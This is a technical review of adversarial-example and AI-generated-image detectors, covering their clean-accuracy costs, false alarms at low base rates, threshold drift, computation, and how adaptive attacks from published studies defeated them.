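The method needs no gradients. An image that passes the test takes four passes through the image encoder, and a corrected one takes fourteen.

Robust accuracy hardly changes between 1/255 and 16/255, which suggests that the attacks are not using their budget well against this defence. As with TRIM, accuracy at the smallest budget is an upper limit for accuracy at larger ones, so the true figure at 16/255 can't be above 58.5%. Malik and colleagues generated every attack on plain CLIP, and optimising these attacks for longer didn't necessarily lower the defended system's accuracy further. On nine datasets at 16/255, ReACT-CLIP scored 64.3% against PGD with 100 steps but 57.2% against a C&W attack with ten.

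## What do these defences cost on clean inputs?

In most uses nearly all inputs are clean, so even a small loss of clean accuracy, such as ReACT-CLIP's 1.1 points, can outweigh what a defence gains against attacks. A defence may reject clean inputs or change correct predictions to wrong ones. It also takes extra computation, and someone has to collect data to set its thresholds.

### Correct labels that TRIM changes

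TRIM inverts the label of every image it flags, so a false alarm on a correctly labelled image creates an error. The table shows clean accuracy before and after Zhang and colleagues added TRIM to four detectors. The last two columns are calculated from their results.

| Detector and dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | Loss in points | Correct labels inverted | Break-even share of attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
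| CNNSpot, ProGAN | 99.89 → 98.90 | 0.99 | 1.0–1.1% | 1.1% |
| UnivFD, ProGAN | 98.76 → 98.18 | 0.58 | 0.6–1.8% | 0.7% |
| FreqNet, ProGAN | 95.78 → 93.47 | 2.31 | 2.4–6.8% | 3.5% |
| NPR, ProGAN | 95.68 → 92.22 | 3.46 | 3.6–8.1% | 3.7% |
| CNNSpot, GenImage | 95.49 → 89.56 | 5.93 | 6.2–10.9% | 6.6% |
| UnivFD, GenImage | 91.79 → 85.19 | 6.60 | 7.2–16.1% | 8.0% |
| FreqNet, GenImage | 95.83 → 85.72 | 10.11 | 10.5–14.9% | 15.4% |
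| NPR, GenImage | 95.44 → 92.01 | 3.43 | 3.6–8.4% | 3.8% |

The accuracy loss understates how many correct labels TRIM inverts, because TRIM also inverts some wrong labels, which corrects them. If a is the bare detector's accuracy, f the share of correct labels inverted and c the share of wrong labels inverted, the loss is a × f − (1 − a) × c. The fourth column gives the range of f as c goes from 0 to 1.

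With TRIM, clean accuracy on GenImage fell by an average of 6.5 percentage points, and FreqNet made more than three times as many errors. On ProGAN, CNNSpot's errors rose from 11 to 110 per 10,000 images. Zhang and colleagues call the loss of clean accuracy minor, which is fair for ProGAN if the loss is measured in percentage points.

The last column shows the share of images that must be adversarial before TRIM corrects more labels than it spoils. The calculation uses the average accuracy over the paper's six main attacks, which were designed without taking TRIM into account, and counts all errors equally. For FreqNet on GenImage, the share is more than one in seven.

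DiffPure and TPAP, which try to clean the image, lowered clean accuracy far more than TRIM did, to between 49.8% and 71.3%. Feature squeezing preserved more clean accuracy than TRIM in three of the eight combinations, including FreqNet on GenImage (95.2% against 85.7%), but it gave much less protection. On images from unfamiliar generators, TRIM sometimes raised clean accuracy, because inverting labels does little harm when the detector is already close to guessing.

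Compression and blur could make the losses worse by weakening the cues a detector relies on. TRIM's tests applied JPEG compression (qualities 100 to 50) and blur (standard deviations of 1 to 10 pixels) only to attacked images. If a website's compression reduced CNNSpot's margin on a clean image from 10 to 3, the entropy would rise to 0.19 and TRIM would invert a correct label. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

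### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a website checks one million images, 100 of which are adversarial. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is true. In general, if π is the share of attacked inputs, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of true alarms is

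πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

For half the alarms in this example to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, finds that it is still unclear what counts as a low false alarm rate. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a model for finding malicious commands among ordinary ones that produced far more false positives than expected. Its developers later traced this to the rarity of attacks.

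A high detection rate can therefore be misleading on its own. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports detecting at least 98.8% of attacks on ImageNet, with a false positive rate below 55% at the largest budget. At 55%, the website would have to handle about 550,000 false alarms. The paper assumes the service already has a useful fallback for rejected inputs.

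*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) recommends reporting the share of alarms that are true at a stated base rate. It also recommends measuring how many legitimate interactions proceed without interruption, since a system could prevent many attacks by intervening every time.

What the website does with flagged images matters as much as how many there are. The next table is based on three assumptions: there are two classes, the classifier gets every attacked image wrong and every clean image right, and the reviewer makes no mistakes.

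| Response to an alarm | Wrong labels at the end | Images for a person to check |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 0 |
| Send the image to a person | 5 | 10,094 |
| Invert the label | 10,004 | 0 |

Inverting the labels corrects 95 errors but creates 9,999 new ones. It reduces the total number of errors only if more than about 1% of the images are adversarial. Human review avoids the new errors, but at 20 seconds per image it would take about 56 hours to find 95 attacks. Assuming a perfect reviewer is also less realistic for detecting AI-generated images than for telling dogs from cats, because a person may not be able to tell a good synthetic image from a photograph.

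### Ordinary mistakes that look like attacks

Clean images that a classifier gets wrong are more likely than others to trigger a false alarm. The flip test from Bahat and colleagues detected these mistakes with an AUROC of 0.814 on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. On ImageNet, the AUROC was 0.852 for top-1 errors, where the classifier's first choice is wrong, and 0.823 for top-5 errors, where the right class isn't among its first five choices.

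A classifier with 81% accuracy, like the one Bahat and colleagues used, would get 8,100 of 10,000 clean ImageNet images right and 1,900 wrong. If the detection threshold flags 5% of the correct predictions and 40% of the mistakes, which is plausible for an AUROC of 0.85, it raises 405 false alarms on correct predictions and 760 on mistakes. About two thirds of the false alarms therefore come from ordinary classification errors.

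Whether flagging ordinary mistakes is a drawback depends on the system's purpose. If flagged images go to a reviewer, catching these mistakes is useful. If there are only two classes, switching the label of a misclassified image corrects it. But a security team that treats every alarm as evidence of an attack would waste time on hard photographs. A higher threshold would help, because C&W images generally had higher divergences than ordinary mistakes in Bahat and colleagues' tests, but it would also miss more attacks.

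*Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) describes a detector that compares a classifier's predictions before and after smoothing an image. The detector raised a false alarm on one ambiguous clean image because the classifier mistook it for a lemon after smoothing. Ambiguous images also made the detector miss some attacks.

Unfamiliar images can also cause false alarms, because they can make a classifier less confident. Tests that use only images the classifier originally labelled correctly, as Han and colleagues' did, don't measure how often its ordinary mistakes cause false alarms.

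### Why thresholds drift

Entropy depends on the scale of the logits, which varies with the architecture, the training and any later calibration, which adjusts the probabilities to match how often the classifier is right. With two classes, a clean image whose logits differ by 4.5 has an entropy of 0.06. Calibrating the classifier with a temperature of 1.5 reduces the difference to 3 and raises the entropy to 0.19. A detector that flags entropies above 0.1 would accept the image before calibration and flag it afterwards.

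An entropy limit also has to change with the number of classes. A limit of 0.1 corresponds to a top probability of about 98% with two classes, and about 99.2% with a thousand classes if the remaining probability is spread evenly.

Thresholds can also stop working when the images change. Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, found that CNNSpot's logits for fake images from unfamiliar generators shifted towards "real". A score of zero was then no longer the best boundary between the two classes. They explain this with Bayes' rule, by which the ideal score is

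log(P(x | fake) / P(x | real)) + log(P(fake) / P(real))

New generators change the first term, and the second depends on the share of images that are fake. The second term is zero for a detector trained on equal numbers of real and fake images, but it should be −6.9 if only one image in a thousand is fake where the detector is used.

Yang and colleagues correct for such shifts by adding a constant to every logit. They fit the constant on a small sample of the new images, with or without labels, and leave the detector's weights unchanged. This moves the decision boundary but also changes every margin, so anyone who combines it with an entropy test has to reset the entropy limits. For example, subtracting 6.9 from a fake image's logit of 10 leaves 3.1. The label is still correct, but the entropy rises to 0.18, above CNNSpot's upper limit in TRIM.

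von Stryk and Keuper (2026), in *LAION-Mobile*, show how much the choice of sample data can matter. They ran twelve detectors of AI-generated images on real smartphone photographs, using 9,115 photographs for all but one detector. For each detector, they chose the threshold at which the rates of false alarms and missed fakes were equal, first on older images related to ProGAN and then on a modern benchmark called NTIRE 2026. The table covers three detectors that Zhang and colleagues also used with TRIM.

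| Detector | AUROC on NTIRE 2026 | Real photos called fake, older threshold | Real photos called fake, modern threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 0.600 | 0.2% | 39.1% |
| CNNSpot | 0.471 | 10.5% | 17.4% |
| NPR | 0.420 | 46.6% | 60.2% |

These are the detectors' own errors, without any defence against attacks. UnivFD's older threshold wrongly flags few real photographs, but von Stryk and Keuper found that it catches almost no modern fakes. Changing the threshold would not fix CNNSpot or NPR on the modern benchmark, because both rank real and fake images worse than chance. TRIM would start from these errors, and its entropy limits for ProGAN may fit phone photographs no better. The photographs came mostly from phones released before 2018, so they provide little evidence about the effects of heavier image processing in newer phones.

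### An audit of training-free image detectors

Drift is also a problem for tests that compare an image with an altered copy. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, audited two kinds of score for recognising synthetic images. They did not test adversarial attacks, but one of the scores closely resembles a transformation test. It measures the cosine similarity between an image's embeddings before and after noise is added, on the assumption that real images are more stable than fake ones.

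The table gives the AUROC at three noise levels, for pixel values between 0 and 1. Wukong is an image generator from the same family as Stable Diffusion.

| Noise level | All seven generators | BigGAN | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Wukong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.793 | 0.967 | 0.534 | 0.598 |
| 0.05 | 0.691 | 0.933 | 0.405 | 0.444 |
| 0.30 | 0.361 | 0.446 | 0.149 | 0.169 |

At a noise level of 0.05, fake images from Stable Diffusion and Wukong were more stable than real photographs, so the score ranked them in the wrong order. At 0.30, this happened with six of the seven generators. The false stability of attacked images in CLIP also reverses when the noise level changes. A defender who changes the noise level may therefore have to reverse the direction of the test as well as move the threshold.

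Preprocessing also had a large effect. The other score measures how closely an autoencoder can reconstruct an image. On BigGAN images, one version of this score had an AUROC of 0.911 when Zhou and Wang resized the images and 0.528 when they cropped them at their original resolution.

With another version of the reconstruction score, the AUROC rose from 0.740 to 0.762 after strong JPEG compression, but this increase was misleading. Zhou and Wang traced part of it to GenImage, where the real images are JPEG files and the fakes are PNG files. When they saved all images as high-quality JPEGs before compressing them, the increase fell from 0.022 to 0.011, and nearly all of the rest came from BigGAN. The difference in file formats may also affect TRIM's results on GenImage.

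The audit used 1,500 images, with only 100 fakes from each generator, so the smaller differences it found are uncertain. It also measured only AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. A detector can keep its AUROC under compression and still produce many more false alarms if compression shifts all its scores past a fixed threshold.

### How much data a threshold needs

A threshold set for 1% false positives on 1,000 clean images depends on the ten highest scores, so the true false positive rate could easily be between 0.5% and 1.7%. *PASA* (2024), which presents another detector, warns that thresholds set for 1%, 5% or 10% on validation images are very unlikely to give exactly those rates on test images. For instance, feature squeezing exceeded its 5% target on ImageNet.

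When attacks are rare, a defender needs much more data to test a detector. If the detector flags none of n clean images, its true false positive rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, which is roughly what the website with one million images would need, the defender has to test about 30,000 clean images and get no false alarms. Those images must also resemble what the system will receive, and the defender has to repeat the test when the classifier or the image source changes.

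TRIM has several thresholds to set. Choosing them by comparing clean and attacked images requires a sample of attacked images, and the resulting thresholds may not suit other attacks.

### Computation

Computing entropy takes no extra pass through the classifier, because the defender already has the prediction. A flip test takes two passes in total. TRIM takes one pass for images it flags by entropy and two for the rest. The dropout detectors that Bahat and colleagues compared with their own used 30 or 50 passes.

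Methods that optimise the image take gradient steps, and each step requires a forward and a backward pass. A backward pass that computes only the gradient with respect to the image takes about as much computation as a forward pass. The hedge defence takes 20 steps and then classifies the image, so it should take about 41 times as long as the classifier alone. Croce and colleagues measured 46 times, and they note that such figures depend on the hardware and the code.

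The table scales the papers' figures for the hedge defence and SOAP, and the number of passes for the other methods, to one million images. It assumes that one pass takes 10 milliseconds.

| Method | Computation compared with one pass | Time for one million images |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1× | 2.8 hours |
| Flip test | 2× | 5.6 hours |
| Dropout | 30–50× | 83–139 hours |
| Hedge defence | 46× | 128 hours |
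| SOAP | 518× | 60 days |

The waiting time for a single image can differ from these totals, because a graphics card can often process an image and its flipped copy together, or run many dropout passes at once, with little extra delay. Gradient steps have to run one after another, because each starts from the image the previous step produced.

A defender can save computation by running the slower correction only on images that a faster test flags. If a flip test flags 1% of the images and the hedge defence runs only on those, the average is about 2.5 passes per image instead of 46. However, any attack that the flip test misses never reaches the correction step.

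## Do these detectors hold against attackers who know them?

Screening images with a fast test before a slow correction works only if attackers can't evade the fast test, and so far they usually can. The flip test from Bahat and colleagues, feature squeezing and most correction methods lost much or all of their protection when attackers targeted them directly. Nobody seems to have published a full attack of this kind on TRIM.

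### Attacking the classifier and the detector together

A classifier with K labels and a detector form one system with K + 1 possible outcomes, the K labels and rejection. An adaptive evaluation looks for an input that this system neither labels correctly nor rejects. If y is the right label, s the detector's score and τ its threshold, the altered input x′ has to meet three conditions:

distance(x, x′) ≤ ε, label(x′) ≠ y, s(x′) ≤ τ

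A fixed attack pursues only the first two and can meet the third only by chance. A high detection rate against such attacks may therefore just mean that their side effects are easy to spot.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* distinguishes three kinds of attacker. The first doesn't know that a detector exists. The second knows the detector and all its parameters. The third knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has to develop attacks on a copy trained on other data.

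A score computed from the model's own output is especially vulnerable to the second attacker. Every attack on a classifier works by changing the logits, and entropy, the margin and the KL divergence from uniform all depend on those logits. Suppose a clean photograph of a cat gets logits of 9 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "horse". If an attacker alters a photograph of a dog until it gets the same three logits, its entropy is also the same. A detector that checks only entropy, whether against one threshold or two, will then accept both photographs or reject both.

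Matching all the logits is harder than getting a wrong label, because the attacker has to control their values as well as their order. Matching them may take a larger perturbation, and only an experiment can show whether it stays within the attack's size limit. Tests that rerun the classifier on a flipped or noisy copy add conditions the attacker must meet, but the defender makes that copy from pixels the attacker controls.

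### When a failed attack looks like a strong defence

Most attacks follow the gradient, so a defence that hides or scrambles the gradient can stop them even though the adversarial examples still exist. This is called gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients. Seven of nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR conference relied on it, according to an appendix of *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026).

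*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that masks its gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps only its largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which activations are kept, so the loss jumps between plateaus, and the gradient on one plateau does not show where the next one is. Ordinary PGD found adversarial examples only by chance. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the average slope over a wider neighbourhood, and fooled the network on almost every image.

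Detectors that use entropy or KL divergence can mask gradients by accident. When a prediction is very confident, the entropy curve is almost flat, so its gradient is almost no help to an optimiser. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* reports a similar problem with Feinman and colleagues' dropout detector. The first adaptive attack combined the classifier and the variance score into one function, but the detector still caught 60% of the attacked images. The variance is computed from probabilities that range over several orders of magnitude, so no single weighting between fooling the classifier and lowering the variance worked.

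The second attempt left the variance out. It looked for images on which many random versions of the network all favoured the same wrong class, using logits instead of probabilities. If all versions agree, the variance is small anyway. This attack fooled the classifier and the detector 98% of the time. With only the first attempt, the detector would have seemed fairly robust.

### Random defences

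Dropout, random crops and added noise make the gradient vary from one random draw to the next, so a perturbation tuned to one draw may fail on another. The evaluator therefore has to average the gradient over many draws, as in expectation over transformation.

Tramèr and colleagues measured the effect of averaging over random draws on ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. On CIFAR-10, an attack that used one draw per step reduced accuracy to 35%, and averaging 40 draws per step reduced it to 15%. It also matters when the attacker averages. The original test of another random defence averaged the finished perturbations from attacks that had each failed, and such an average usually fails too.

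Randomness also gives the attacker more chances. If an image gets past the system with probability q each time, and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

At q = 5%, the attacker has an even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts and a 90% chance within 45. A detector that catches 95% of attacks on the first try offers little protection if the attacker can submit the same file every few seconds. In an extreme case from Tramèr and colleagues, a randomised classifier got unaltered test images wrong 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit an image until the classifier failed. The defender can make the answers vary less by averaging more random draws for each one, but each extra draw adds computation.

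### The ten detectors of 2017

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their developers believed, even when the attacker knew nothing about the detectors, because the original tests had used weak attacks. Against attackers who knew the detectors, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

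The table gives the average L2 size of a successful perturbation for some of these detectors. The attacker knew everything about each one.

| Detector | MNIST, without → with the detector | CIFAR-10, without → with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial inputs | 2.05 → 2.26 | less than 5% larger |
| Separate network that inspects the image | 2.05 → 2.31 | less than 5% larger |
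| Separate network that inspects hidden layers | not reported | 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Density in the last hidden layer | 2.05 → 3.81 | failed without an adaptive attack |
| Dropout variance | 2.05 → 3.68 | about 5 times larger, at 1.1 |

Feinman and colleagues, who introduced the density score, found that it fell for nearly all CIFAR-10 images under a long-running attack. Under C&W, however, the attacked image scored higher than the original 80% of the time, so the drop was specific to the attack they used rather than typical of adversarial examples.

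A detector can also seem effective because of a quirk of the dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel's best detector worked on MNIST because the border pixels of a normal digit are almost always exactly zero, and attacks change them. An attacker can leave those pixels alone. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the detector's measurements showed no difference between normal and adversarial images.

One of the ten defences blurred the image by averaging each 3-by-3 block of pixels. It removed 80% of low-confidence C&W attacks when the attacker ignored it. But the blur acts as a fixed layer at the front of the network, and an attacker who included that layer in the attack needed no larger perturbation than before.

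Dropout did best, and the paper calls it the only one of the ten detectors that was not completely broken. But although evading it on CIFAR-10 took perturbations five times larger, people still could not see them. Their average L2 size was 1.1, which is below the 1.74 produced by changing every pixel value by 8/255, although an L2 attack may change some pixels by more than 8/255.

### The odds that weren't odd

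Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, built their test on noise. Let m(x) be the predicted class's lead in logits over some other class, and let η be random noise. The detector computes

m(x) − average of m(x + η)

The detector measures how much noise reduces the predicted class's lead over each other class. Clean images should lose little of this lead, so the detector rejects an image if the loss exceeds a threshold for any of the other classes.

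The numbers in this table are invented, but they show why common attacks fail the test.

| Image | Lead before noise | Average lead with noise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Attacked with PGD | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Attacked with C&W at kappa 0 | 0.5 | −6 | 6.5 |
| Attacked to resemble a clean image | 10 | 8 | 2 |

PGD makes the wrong label's lead abnormally large, and C&W leaves the image so close to the decision boundary that noise pushes it back across. Roth and colleagues tested an adaptive attack that combined PGD with averaging over the noise. It made the wrong label more stable, but the label's lead remained abnormally large, so the detector still caught most of the images.

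On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the original paper claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 17% by crafting attacks to match the logits of a clean image from another class. A stronger version of the detector, which used ten kinds of noise and needed thousands of passes per image, detected only 10%. Each additional test had forced the defender to loosen the thresholds to avoid false alarms. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none of the attacks. This was below its false positive rate, so the attacked images looked more normal to it than clean ones. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran had independently published a very similar attack in 2019.

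These results are for an ordinarily trained classifier. Tramèr and colleagues expect that matching logits would probably fail against an adversarially trained one, whose logits are harder to control, but they leave that combination as an open question. Han and colleagues' results with two models are consistent with this expectation: their detector kept much more of its AUROC under a joint attack when the protected classifier was adversarially trained.

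### Noise stability combined with distance to the boundary

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, tried to close this gap with two checks that seem to place opposing demands on the attacker. First, the prediction must not change much under random noise, which rules out images right beside the decision boundary. Second, an attack on the received image must be able to change its label within a certain number of steps, which rules out images pushed far past the boundary.

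Clean images pass both checks because the effects of random pixel changes on a score mostly cancel out, while the effects of a deliberate attack add up. A clean image can therefore resist random noise and still be a few attack steps from another label.

Tramèr and colleagues found that many adversarial examples can be both stable enough to pass the defence's first check and close enough to the decision boundary to pass its second, a combination the defence assumes is impossible. They made a confidently misclassified version of each image, then searched between it and the original for a point with both properties. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught nothing on either dataset.

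The original paper also included an adaptive attack. In one setting, with a perturbation budget of 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1, PGD succeeded only 8.5% of the time with the standard loss and 32% with a margin-based loss. Tramèr and colleagues give two explanations for these low rates. The adaptive attack had to optimise four goals at once, and the first probably dominated the others. The attack code also used the raw size of the gradient, whereas standard PGD uses only its sign. When a classifier is confident, the gradient can be 100,000 times smaller than it is near the decision boundary, so the attack barely changed the input. Hu and colleagues' second check ran the same code, and Tramèr and colleagues think the check would probably have worked better with standard PGD.

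### What went wrong in the other evaluations

Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, including these two, and bypassed them all. Unlike the 2017 papers, nearly all the papers that proposed these defences had reported adaptive attacks. The table gives the accuracy of five more defences on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of about 8/255.

| Defence | Original paper | Re-measured | Main weakness of the original test |
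|---|---|---|---|
| Network that keeps only its largest activations, adversarially trained | 50.0% | 0.16% | Relied on gradients that the defence scrambles |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 50% | 32% | Did not average over the random pixels |
| Mixup inference, which blends the input with random images | 57% | 43.9% | Averaged the results of failed attacks |
| Ensemble based on error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Unstable arithmetic hid the gradient |
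| One adversarially trained detector per class | 30% | 11% | Spent the budget on fooling detectors that didn't matter |

Mixup inference is the closest of the five to a training-free defence, since it acts only when the classifier is in use. In its test, the model was 42.5% accurate under attack without the defence, so mixup inference added at most about one point. The ensemble and the network with scrambled gradients did worse still. An adversarially trained network of ordinary design does better than both.

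Another of the thirteen used KL divergence. It combined a generative classifier, which works out how well each label would explain the image, with a detector that rejected images whose prediction had a high KL divergence from the average prediction for the predicted class. Even when an attack targeted only the classifier, the detector caught just 10% of the attacked images on CIFAR-10 and 20% on MNIST.

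Tramèr and colleagues then tried the obvious adaptive attack of minimising the KL divergence directly, but it took a lot of computation and failed. They instead gave the attacked image the same internal features as a clean image of another class. The classifier's output then also resembled its output for the clean image, so the KL divergence fell even though the attack didn't try to lower it. This attack succeeded every time on CIFAR-10.

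### Attacks that leave the label alone

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) presents an attack that corrupts a model's confidence estimates without changing its accuracy. A defence that relies on those estimates can then reject correct predictions and accept wrong ones. The usual definition of an adversarial example does not cover this attack because it requires a wrong label.

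For a detector with an upper entropy limit of 0.1, two classes and the margins from earlier sections, the effect looks like this:

| Prediction | Before the attack | After the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | margin 6, entropy 0.017 | margin 3, entropy 0.19 | false alarm |
| Wrong | margin 1, entropy 0.58 | margin 6, entropy 0.017 | error accepted |

As with TRIM, an attacker can cause the false alarm with a smaller change in the margin than a wrong label requires. An attacker whose perturbation budget is too small to fool the classifier may therefore still be able to make its detector useless by triggering false alarms.

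Clean accuracy and the detection rate on mislabelled inputs do not reveal this weakness, but it matters wherever an alarm has consequences. Someone could flood a review team with altered but correctly labelled images, or get a genuine photograph flagged to discredit it.

### Detector-aware tests in 2026

By 2026, some developers were attacking their own detectors from the start. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) ran a separate attack against each of three detectors, with a budget of 8/255. Two are training-free scores that flag low confidence, one using the maximum probability and the other, called energy, using all the logits. The third is their own method, which trains a second network on adversarial examples and flags an image when that network gives the classifier's label a low probability.

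| Detector | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, STL-10 | Successful attacks that the detector accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.027 | 0.091 | 0.016 | 97.2–99.9% |
| Energy | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.012 | 97.0–99.9% |
| Trained verifier | 0.791 | 0.808 | 0.799 | 51.3–57.2% |

AUROCs this close to zero mean that the attacked images usually looked more normal to the detectors than clean ones did. An entropy band, which also rejects images whose entropy is too low, might well have caught them, though the experiment didn't include one. But these attacks pushed confidence up because the detectors flagged only low confidence. Against a band, an attacker would aim for the middle of the accepted range, as Tramèr and colleagues did against Roth and colleagues' test.

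The trained verifier did far better but still accepted more than half of the successful attacks, at a false positive rate of about 5%. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far switched to a C&W-style attack with an L2 limit of 3.0, the verifier accepted 95.6% on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on SVHN, but 37.6% on STL-10. Image size may explain part of the difference. STL-10 images have nine times as many pixels, so the same L2 limit is spread over more values and allows a smaller change to each.

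Most of the verifier's strength came from training on attacks that targeted it. Without that training, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.817 to 0.010 and it accepted 99.8% of the attacks. The comparison is harsh because the verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and would have made many of the same mistakes.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, also used attacks on both the classifier and the detector for their final tests of another trained detector.

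### Detectors of AI-generated images that have no classifier

Some training-free detectors of AI-generated images seem safe from attackers who know how they work, because they contain no classifier to fool. They measure the error when an image generator's autoencoder reconstructs an image. This error is usually lower for the generator's own images than for photographs, so a low error suggests a fake.

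*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* tested three detectors of this kind, AEROBLADE, HFI and RDD. The autoencoder is a neural network, so an attacker can use its gradients to search for a small change that makes a fake image harder to reconstruct. At perturbation budgets of 3/255 to 4/255, the AUROC of all three detectors generally fell to 0.5 or below.

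The attack targeted the assumption that all three detectors share, and images prepared with one autoencoder also worked against detectors that used another. Light JPEG compression or blur improved detection slightly, but stronger compression worsened it. A defender can't easily keep the autoencoder secret, because it has to match the generator that made the fake, and for open models the forger already has it.

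RDD has an optional second score, based on how well the generator's diffusion model can remove noise from the image's compressed code. In a test on 100 Midjourney images, this score was close to guessing on unaltered fakes but became more useful as the attack grew stronger, so using both scores recovered some of the lost detection. However, the attack did not target the second score, so this too was a test against an attacker who knows only part of the defence. The whole study used 300 fake and 100 real images, enough to show a collapse in AUROC but too few to rank the detectors reliably.

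Trained detectors are no safer. In *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026) attacked four of them with full access, and their average detection rate for fakes fell to between 0.35% and 1.56%, depending on the attack.

### Do larger perturbations or secrecy save these defences?

Defenders have two replies to this record. The first is that an adaptive attack needs more distortion. That is true of dropout, and of the flip test at a low temperature, where most of the attacks that succeeded needed visible changes. How much the extra distortion helps depends on whether anyone looks at the image. It hinders a forger who wants people to believe a picture, but distortion that only a person would notice doesn't protect an automated filter with no human viewer. A larger average perturbation is also weak evidence of robustness if it still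 fits the attack budget, as it seems to on CIFAR-10.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, keeping the exact parameters secret did little to protect the dropout and density detectors from an attacker who had to practise on a copy. On MNIST, perturbations made to fool the dropout detector on one network also worked on another, separately trained network 90% of the time, and 98% of the time when they were 15% larger. Against the density detector, an attacker with only 5% of the training data did as well as one with all of it.

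Hiding a detector's existence could help more, since the attacker then has no reason to adapt. But this protection may end as soon as the attacker infers from rejected attempts that something is checking the output. Defences built on public models such as CLIP are also hard to keep secret.

Results against fixed attacks are still useful for a service that mainly receives files made with standard tools, or for an engineer searching old logs for known attacks. They are also useful when an alarm only adds an image to a sample for later study and a miss does little harm. They are a poor guide for moderation, fraud checks or identity checks, where an attacker profits from each success, sees the outcome and can try again. Tramèr and colleagues put the general point as an informal theorem: for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but is not robust.

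### Checks for a credible evaluation

Detectors lack a standard test like the one AutoAttack provides for classifiers, because AutoAttack can't be applied directly to a system that may reject an input. Even on four of the thirteen defences where it could run, it only partly succeeded in two cases that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. The evaluator has to design an attack for each detector, and these checks help to show whether that attack was strong enough:

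- **The objective matches the goal.** A better value should always bring the attack closer to a wrong label that the detector accepts. The original attack on the per-class detectors failed here, because it could raise the scores of detectors that had no say in the decision.
- **Knowing the defence helps.** An adaptive attack that does no better than one that ignores the detector is probably badly designed.
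- **More freedom never hurts the attacker.** Success should rise with the budget and eventually reach 100%. The ensemble with error-correcting codes kept nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1. That budget lets an attacker turn every image the same shade of grey, so no ten-class classifier could really get more than about 10% right. TRIM's higher accuracy at 8/255 than at 1/255 is a warning of the same kind.
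- **Extra effort changes little.** For the per-class detectors, doubling the number of steps and restarting the attack ten times lowered accuracy by only one more point, which is one reason to trust the figure of 11%.
- **Attacks without gradients do no better.** If they do, the defence is probably masking its gradients.
- **The test accounts for randomness.** The attack averages over random draws, and the evaluator checks the final image on fresh draws and reports how success grows with repeated submissions.
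- **The false positive rate is fixed in advance.** *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* suggests reporting at least the detection rate at 1% false positives, on more than MNIST. An accuracy figure alone can hide a flood of false alarms.
- **The attack also covers other limits and goals.** On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, though not on STL-10, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier did much worse under an L2 limit than under the L-infinity limit used in its training. A detector that relies on confidence should also face attacks that keep the label and change only the confidence.
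- **Others can repeat the attack.** The developers of seven of the ten detectors tested in 2017 had not released their code. For all thirteen defences in the 2020 study, the code was public or available on request, which is how Tramèr and colleagues found the missing sign operation in Hu and colleagues' attack.

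## What do the theoretical arguments prove?

Even a careful evaluation shows only that the attacks tried so far have failed. A proof could cover every attack within a perturbation budget, or at least explain why attacked inputs should produce a detectable signal. Zhang and colleagues give three propositions in support of TRIM, but one is false in general and the other two prove less than the defence needs. Other work has stronger theorems, including one that relates the difficulty of detecting attacks to the difficulty of classifying attacked images correctly. Another guarantees that a label chosen by a vote over noisy copies of the input will not change under small perturbations.

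### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

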